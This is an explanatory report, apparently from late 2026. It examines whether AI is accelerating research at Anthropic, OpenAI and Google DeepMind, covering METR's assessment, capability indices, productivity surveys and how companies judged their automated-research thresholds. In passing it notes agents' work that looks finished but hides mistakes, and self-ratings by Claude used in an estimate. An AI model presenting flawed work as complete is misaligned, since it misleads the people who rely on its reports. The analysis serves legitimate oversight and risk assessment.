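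Leaving out uncertain cases could make the reported success rate too high or too low. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks and the classifier can't classify 400 of them. It counts 276 of the other 600 as successes, or 46%. If agents succeeded at only 20% of the unclassified tasks, the true rate would be about 36%. If they succeeded at 70%, it would be about 56%. A researcher who gives up on a bad result without comment may leave less evidence than one who adds a good result to the shared code, in which case the reported rate would be too high.

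The classifier can also mistake a failure for a success. The success rate that it reports is

reported rate = s × q + f × (1 − q)

where *q* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of successes that the classifier recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The March figure of 13% for the longer tasks puts a limit on *f*. As long as the classifier accepts good work at least as readily as bad, it can't have accepted more than 13% of the failures on those tasks.

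But newer agents' failures may look more convincing. OpenAI's researchers complained of work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix. Suppose the classifier correctly labelled 90% of successes in both March and October, but the share of failures it mislabelled as successes rose from 5% to 20%. The true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would then have risen from 21% to 37%, rather than from 23% to 46% as OpenAI reported. The agents would still have improved a good deal, but only about two-thirds as much as reported.

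The estimates of human time may also be wrong. If the classifier treats long, elaborate output as a sign of a hard task, it will place more easy tasks in the longer time bands as agents write more, which will raise the success rates there. OpenAI could check for this by having its researchers estimate times for a sample of tasks without seeing the agents' work.

Even with a perfect classifier, a rise in the success rate could come from better delegation rather than better agents. OpenAI warns that researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. This can matter a lot because success varies so much between kinds of work. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, agents with the success rates in the table would succeed at 36% of them. With equal numbers of each, the same agents would succeed at 52% without improving at either. If researchers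 give better agents harder work, the success rate can instead understate the improvement.

### What researchers would trade for their agents

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation how much headcount or compute they would trade for coding agents. The median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a productivity gain of about 1.67 times. This is within the range from METR's survey, although METR asked a very different question.

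The true factor could be lower. A team that loses 40% of its people would also have fewer meetings, and it would presumably keep its best people. If the smaller team could do 70% of the old work without agents, the agents would only have to make it 1.43 times as productive to match the old output. The trade was also hypothetical. METR asked its respondents a similar question, and the median person said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this evidence weak, partly because employers get most of the value of the tools. It suggests a stricter version in which some respondents actually lose access.

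In another question, OpenAI's researchers had to choose between the newest internal model and a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 chose the newest model. The comparison closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. The answers show a clear preference, but they don't measure how much more the researchers get done.

The interviews in the November study give more detail on which work AI has taken over. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with all of the main ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety still credited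 people with every idea. These accounts rely on a few people's memories, but they suggest that, in pretraining at least, AI has begun to help develop ideas, the part of research that had previously sped up least.

### Why a company gains less than its researchers report

Researchers tend to give agents the work that agents do well. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that agents do 46% of the research in that range. Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings used for this estimate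 came from Claude itself.

Suppose those weights reflect how long the tasks took before AI. Even if the work that Claude now leads took people no time, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast overall, because the other 74% would still take as long. Claude also helps with much of that other work, so the total gain can be larger, but leading 26% of the work could not by itself bring the gain close to twelvefold.

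People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. *Anthropic Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work, Report 50% Productivity Gain* (2026) summarises an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, which put this extra work at 27% of their work with Claude. Since they used Claude for 60% of their work, about 16% of the total was extra. Excluding it reduces their reported 50% gain to about 26%. The extra work presumably has some value, so the true gain lies between 26% and 50%.

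Faster work in one part of a company can create a queue in another. An improvement to a model has to pass through design, testing and infrastructure before it reaches a main training run, and OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. If ten teams each develop improvements twice as fast, the group that combines them may still be able to try only 20 in the next large training run. Every team can then accurately report that its output has doubled, but the model improves only to the extent that the group has better improvements to choose from.

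Averages are similarly misleading, because some researchers use AI far more than others. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI used $23,000 worth of agent work a day, almost ten times the median. If one of ten researchers becomes ten times as productive and the other nine become 1.5 times as productive, the group is 2.35 times as productive on average. But if each must finish an equal share of a project and nobody can take over a colleague's share, the project goes only 1.5 times as fast.

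A survey of agent users would miss some of the people who benefit. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help, and posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for such questions. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments have seen attendance fall. One team has stopped holding them and uses the time to improve its systems.

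## Has AI progress inside the companies sped up, and is AI the cause?

Researchers who save hours with AI may not produce better models any sooner. To tell whether progress has sped up, a company has to compare how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved in an earlier period. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. Both findings depend heavily on a capability index.

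### From test scores to a pace of progress

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually saturate it. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. In the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, each AI model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

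where α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. The curve has the same shape as the one behind METR's time horizon, but here the difficulty comes from how well models do and not from how long people take.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 would score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. At 160 it would score 88% and 50%, and at 170 it would score 95% and 73%, so the easier benchmark would be nearly saturated while the harder one could still separate models. Because some models were tested on both, the index can put all the models on the same scale, including those tested on only one benchmark.

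The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so the useful number is how many points models gain in a year. If a hypothetical company's best model scored 140 in October 2024, 150 in October 2025 and 169 in October 2026, it gained 10 points in the first year and 19 in the second. At the first year's pace, 19 points would have taken 1.9 years, so the company's acceleration of progress is 1.9.

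Real data are less tidy because an analyst fits lines through the scores of many models, and each score is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch's recent estimate for the best models is 14 points a year, so that interval covers about half a year of progress. The errors in the two slopes also compound. If the invented company's earlier pace was between 9 and 11 points a year and its later pace was between 17 and 21, its acceleration could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3.

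The analyst also has to decide whether the trend sped up, and when. Searching a noisy series for the date of the sharpest change will turn one up even if the underlying trend is steady. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, some straight and some that steepen, and checks which best predicts scores left out of the fit. In April 2026, three of the four measures Epoch tested showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

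An acceleration figure also depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR's time horizon used to double every seven months and more recently doubled every four, so progress became 1.75 times as fast if we count doublings. Measured in hours, the horizon was already growing faster and faster while the doubling time was constant. Counting points on an index is a reasonable convention, but ten points near the top may not take the same amount of research as ten points lower down.

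### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave it access to:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, for pretraining and for reinforcement learning
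- figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents
- records that credit particular pieces of progress to particular people
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with important staff

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Its redactions to the public version also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

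The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

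METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the other data, is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they still disagree, according to the German translation of METR's text in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch).

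METR had not expected a doubling. New ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from growth in compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the overall rate of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecast thezvi cites, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives these models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

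These three internal models also change the shape of the curve. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. The internal models keep rising after that jump. But three models are few, and points at the end of a line strongly affect its slope. The fit must also date every model in the same way. If it dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, which comes perhaps three months before release, 15 months of progress would look like 12, and the slope would be a quarter too steep.

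METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with certain models left out. Almost every version showed progress at around twice the earlier pace, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

### Why METR credits AI

METR first examined the most obvious alternative explanation, computing power. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but it was already adding compute quickly before the acceleration. If training compute triples every year, it adds about the same number of index points each year, so it can make the line steeper only by growing faster. METR saw the figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in the number of chips Anthropic uses for experiments remains a possible explanation, since it could also speed up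 research.

A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a big breakthrough could each have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they can explain why it has lasted so long. One good idea raises the scores of the next model and all later models, after which the annual gain returns to what it was. To sustain the faster gains for a year, the company would need to find ideas of that size more often than before, and that increase would also need an explanation.

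The direct evidence that AI caused the speedup is mostly its timing and what researchers say. The trend line steepened in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that his colleagues had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Claude was also leading a growing share of the research. METR heard that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It gave very little weight to the staff polls that put the productivity gain at about 12 times.

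METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

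The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. AI's contribution grew throughout the year, and in February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development. If AI were the main cause from the start, the pace should have climbed gradually rather than nearly doubling in October 2025. A model released in October also draws on research from the months before, when the available agents were weaker. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Its account therefore holds only if those causes faded as AI took over, or if the pace kept rising. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, which gives some support for a rising pace.

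The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch connects these changes to reasoning models and to the companies' greater use of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, had a time horizon of about four minutes, so models of that period could hardly have done much of the research. A new training method was enough to make progress 1.9 times as fast, so the same speedup at Anthropic two years later is not evidence of automation by itself. The case that AI caused it has to come from the other data.

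Attributing 80% of the speedup to AI is also hard to reconcile with what we know about researchers' productivity. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. In Anthropic's worked example, compute and algorithms each supply half of a normal year's progress. AI mostly helps with algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to add 0.72 to the total. In the Cobb–Douglas model with fixed compute for experiments, that would require about six times as much research labour if labour's exponent, *a*, is 0.5, and 3.6 times as much if it is 0.7. Both figures are above the better estimates of the productivity gain in mid-2026, which were between 1.5 and 2.5 times.

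The two kinds of evidence agree at the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of that extra speed, researchers need to be only about 2.2 times as productive. The mismatch at 1.9 times could arise because the productivity estimates come from before Anthropic's staff had the strongest internal models, or because AI helps staff get more out of each experiment, which the simple model leaves out. But those internal models arrived late in the year that the slope covers. This favours the lower half of METR's range, unless the redacted evidence is very strong.

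### A bigger model, a slow start or easier tests

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose that 5 of the 19 points the invented company gained in its second year came from one unusually large model. The other 14 are the underlying pace, which is 1.4 times the old one. If the company can't make another jump of that size, its later models will improve at that slower pace.

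Some independent evidence supports a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. He thinks a company can bring future progress forward this way but can't keep doing it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another analysis of Mythos, cites leaked information about a new tier of models above Opus. It guesses that training took about 10^27 arithmetic operations, but notes that this is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend in training compute.

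Outsiders have to guess at these figures, but METR saw Anthropic's records of training compute and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the index was the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair answer to the claim that METR made a mistake, but it doesn't give readers a way to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

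An acceleration figure also rises if the earlier period was unusually slow. If the invented company would normally have gained 12 points in its first year but gained only 10 because of bad luck, its true acceleration is about 1.6. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may simply have caught up. Catching up is easier than leading because competitors have already shown which approaches work. The acceleration looked smaller when METR compared Anthropic with other companies instead of with its own past.

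Catching up can't be the whole explanation. Rodriguez describes the three internal models as better than anything the public has seen, so Anthropic has passed what its competitors had shown publicly. METR's overall judgement also uses a baseline that begins in March 2024, about when Epoch's index sped up, so it leaves out most of the slower years before reasoning models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data because he expected to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

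The most serious limitation is that the index consists mostly of tasks graded by programs, the kind that reinforcement learning improves most. If a company does more of this training each year, its index can rise faster than its models' usefulness in research. That would fit the growing gap Naam sees between test results and real work. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch's, which would steepen the slope only if the resulting advantage grew over time.

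Benchmarks can miss real progress as well. METR points out that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. A saturated test can't measure such gains, so we can't assume that progress on open-ended work is slower than the index suggests. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks for this reason, and is less certain about broader ones.

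Anthropic's measured progress probably has accelerated, since even Ord's reading gives 1.4. Bigger models alone probably don't explain the acceleration, given the training-compute records. The evidence that AI is now the largest single cause is decent but much less direct. METR saw nothing in algorithms, data or either kind of compute that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this forecast.

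### Google DeepMind's steadier line

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and called the risk from such acceleration low for now. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main evidence.

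AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Agents completed 11.9% of proposed code changes on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% ranged from code an engineer wrote by hand to code an agent finished after a single correction, so that figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. A person reviewed every change before release. The 12 senior managers and specialists Google surveyed said people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal test.

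Google's capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate was about 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and compute.

The lack of a significant change in Google's data does not show that progress stayed steady. The monthly rates before and after the chosen date differ by 0.027 points. If the usual 95% interval around that difference is symmetric and includes zero, it must extend to at least 0.054. The new rate could then be as high as 0.145 points a month, or 1.6 times the old rate. The data cover only about six months after the chosen date, which is too short a period to distinguish a steady pace from a considerable acceleration.

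Google's leaders have described the same period differently. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were helping to create their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu went further in a November interview, crediting this self-improvement with the recent leap in the models' capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

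Kavukcuoglu may have been talking partly about newer models. Google has released three other versions of Gemini 4, called Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and its researchers have had Argon to work with. AI might also only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. But Kavukcuoglu gave no index or earlier pace for comparison. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and Google itself attributed Argon's score in October to more compute. His statement can't replace the October analysis, but it is a reason for Google to repeat it with the new models.

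### OpenAI's two measures of output

In its November study, OpenAI measured the results of its research with an internal version of Epoch's index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024.

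Dividing one by the other gives about 1.2, but this ratio doesn't measure acceleration, because the two periods overlap and Epoch's estimate is not OpenAI's own earlier pace. OpenAI also warns that its models score higher on its version of the index than on Epoch's. If that version made every difference between models 17% larger, that would account for the whole gap without any change in the pace of progress.

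At the end of November, OpenAI published a second measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody has to write or grade tasks to measure perplexity, which avoids one weakness of a capability index. But perplexity covers only pretraining, and it can change with the data or with how text is divided into tokens.

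On this measure, OpenAI's progress accelerated steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. It also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI gives AI a much smaller role in its own acceleration than METR gives it in Anthropic's.

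Perplexity is also an extreme case of a slow baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pretraining then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. If the earlier pace is close to zero, almost any later improvement produces an enormous ratio. But OpenAI's models still clearly became much more capable in those three years, mostly through training after pretraining. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

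### Different companies or different measures?

| Company | Measure | Periods compared | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its version of Epoch's index | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Google DeepMind | Index of 92 tests | Before and after April 1, 2026 | About 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI | Its version of Epoch's index, against Epoch's own | Since August 2025, against all leading models since late 2024 | About 1.2, not like for like |

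The choice of dates alone could explain much of the difference between Anthropic and Google. Suppose the invented company, which gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards, had divided its history in April 2026, as Google did. The 18 months before April 2026 would include a year at the old pace and six months at the new one, for an average of 13 points a year. The measured acceleration would then be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. With only six months of data after the split, the acceleration might well not be statistically significant.

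The estimates also depend on which models are included. Anthropic's rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models, and an index of released models will always be some months behind what a company's researchers are using. Because the companies build their indices from different tests, a point on Google's index doesn't convert to a fixed number of points on Anthropic's. The ratios are easier to compare, but only if progress speeds up about as much on one set of tests as on the other.

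The companies probably differ too. Google's researchers had weaker models for most of 2026. After reading Argon's documentation, thezvi considered it a substantial advance for Google but still preferred models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents at Google DeepMind handled 12% of code changes without human help in September, while Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. These shares measure different things, since Claude can lead a task while a person supervises, but together they suggest that Anthropic relied more on AI. If AI speeds up research, progress should have accelerated more at Anthropic, and the estimates suggest that it did.

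The companies could settle much of this by analysing their data in the same way. Each could run its released and unreleased models on a shared set of private tests, date every model by the end of its training, and report the slopes before and after several fixed dates. Google would then have a figure for October 2025 and Anthropic one for April 2026. If Anthropic's figure for April fell to about 1.3, the apparent disagreement would mostly come from differences in method.

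## How have the companies used this evidence in their threshold decisions?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Over the previous year, it had judged successive models to be below that threshold, relying first on benchmarks, then on staff surveys, and later on estimates of how fast its models were improving and arguments about the cause.

### Opus 4.5 and 4.6: surveys take over from tests

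When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its lower threshold was still the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic judged the model to be below this threshold in its system card, the testing and safety document published with each model. But Opus 4.5 had come close to saturating the AI research tests, so the judgement depended on a staff survey. Anthropic would consider the model below the threshold if most respondents both thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and put their own productivity gain at less than threefold.

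AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold but thought the published evidence was weak. Anthropic's rule would have cleared a model that 40% of its staff believed could do the job. Greenblatt argued that if even a quarter of them said so, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. His own confidence came mostly from outside the card: METR's time horizons, an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not much larger than its predecessors, and guesses about how Anthropic had run its tests and survey. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and add research tasks that take a person a week or more.

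Another weakness in the productivity half of the rule is that "most say less than threefold" tests only the median. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3, so the model passed, but it would have failed if Anthropic had used the mean. There is a case for using the mean, because a few researchers whose output really rises tenfold can matter a great deal to a company's progress. But a few exaggerated reports can also raise the mean, and when METR later checked people who reported gains that large, it found little to support most of their answers.

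By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the tests had saturated. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's threshold decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey that small can't rule out much, even if everyone gives the same answer. If 17% of the research staff thought a model could replace a junior colleague, there would still be a 5% chance that 16 people picked at random would all say it couldn't (0.83 to the 16th power).

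### What METR found wrong with the February report

Anthropic also published a risk report in February, arguing that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

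METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because of later evidence. Its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate any of those fields. The lack of such reports is a simple form of field evidence, and it is fairly good once many people have used a model for months, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release the model.

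METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher gives the same answer as someone who thinks there is a 1% chance. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

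Its other objection was that Anthropic had ignored the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. If AI made every researcher four times as productive but couldn't replace any of them, all 16 respondents could honestly say that the model is no substitute for a junior colleague. Yet with fixed compute and an *a* of 0.5 in the Cobb–Douglas model, progress would double, which the February argument could not have detected. METR later heard a similar account at Anthropic, where most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people.

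### Mythos Preview: from productivity to progress

In April 2026, Anthropic had to address acceleration directly with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, and its models' scores had begun to rise faster. Anthropic still judged the model below the threshold, which by then was two years of progress in one year.

The first step in its argument was to convert productivity into progress. By Anthropic's estimate, doubling the pace would take a gain of roughly 40-fold, against about fivefold by Redwood Research's. In the Cobb–Douglas model, each of these estimates implies a value for *a*, and that value gives the pace of progress for any other productivity gain:

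| Gain needed to double progress | Implied *a* | Progress from a 4-fold gain | Progress from a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

Both conversions put a fourfold gain below the threshold, though Redwood Research's puts it close. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in the autumn would cross the threshold under one conversion but not the other, so the choice of conversion would decide the result if people trusted the survey. Anthropic may not have used this formula to reach its 40-fold figure, but any method has to assume something about the value of extra labour when chips are scarce.

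As a second step, Anthropic attributed the faster progress to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the models of the time, according to a passage from the system card that the user andsoitis posted to a discussion site. The company promised to keep watching the trend, especially for signs that AI was contributing to it.

That argument was reasonable in April, but it relies on evidence from the company's latest model. When AI's contribution is growing quickly, AI will have contributed less to that model than it is contributing to the next one.

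### August: "by less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first major report under the July wording of the threshold. It covered the company's models up to July 15, the main ones being Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that its models did not meet the threshold. According to an article on the trading site Webull, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged, and AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. It was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

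Anthropic's published estimate of acceleration was vague. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated from Anthropic's own figures there that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. That rate is just below the threshold of 2, but a reader of the public report could not tell whether the company was almost at its threshold or far below it, at 1.2 for example. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz was grateful for how much else Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed,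 some of it alarming.

For a company whose models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, the difference between progress speeding up 1.97 times and 2 times is 0.3 points a year. Epoch's uncertainty about Gemini 3 Pro's score spans about 7 points. No index could reliably show which side of such a line a company is on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

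### The autumn system cards

On September 1, Anthropic published its next determination in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It again rated the risk as low because the model remained well below the ability of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and because its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's tests were consistent with this assessment.

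The first reason addresses the substitution route. The second, that the model is on trend, is much less reassuring than it sounds, because by METR's calculation the current trend was already almost twice as fast as the old one. A model that fits the faster trend is evidence that the trend is real. Being on trend would count against the model having crossed the threshold only if the trend were safely below it.

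According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave numerical estimates in later cards. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's November report, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Source of the estimate | Models or period | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Up to July 15 | Less than 2 |
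| METR's calculation from the private version | Up to July 15 | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Early autumn | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Autumn | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | Up to October, with unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The estimate changed by more than its distance from the threshold, more likely because the models, data and methods differed than because the pace fell after July and then recovered. "At least 1.5" is also compatible with 2 or even 3, so on its own it could not support a finding that Anthropic was below the threshold.

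### The November dispute

METR published its assessment on November 5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, compared their findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, was not surprised by the acceleration or by her conclusion.

Sam McCandlish gave Anthropic's main response the same day. He is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), and so one of the two people who decide on its risk assessments. In his full statement, printed by ETV Bharat, he accepted many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

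He also defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. The redactions left outsiders with little evidence to argue from. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of an intelligence explosion, who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who was far more worried, also wanted more and better concrete evidence.

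### Why 1.9 does not settle a threshold of 2

Cotra's reading and the opposite one are both reasonable. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of plausible values with 1.9 in the middle, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

How a company treats such a result depends on which mistake it most wants to avoid. It could declare a crossing only when the whole interval lies above 2, which would take an estimate of about 2.5 if the interval had the same proportions. A more cautious company would consider itself below the line only when the whole interval lies below 2, which would take an estimate of about 1.35 or lower. Estimates between those values are inconclusive, including every numerical estimate in the table above. Anthropic's policy does not specify whether the company must show that it has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

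Waiting for more data would not help much, because the answer would come too late to be of much use in deciding on safeguards. The uncertainty in a trend line's slope is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 1.5. If progress really were 1.9 times as fast as before and stayed at that pace, Anthropic would need to reduce its upper margin of error from 47% to 5% to rule out a doubling. That would take nearly four years of data at the current rate of new models, even if Anthropic knew the earlier pace exactly.

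METR's figure of 1.9 compares the current pace of progress with the trend before October 2025, but the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI gave significant help. For example, a company that averaged 10 points a year, gained 12 a year over its best three model generations, and now gains 19 is moving at 1.9 times its average pace but only about 1.6 times its best. Anthropic's figure could therefore be further below 2 under the stricter comparison.

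The attribution requirement is easier to meet because a plausible case is enough. METR's 80% estimate could be far too high and still satisfy it.

### How Anthropic decided

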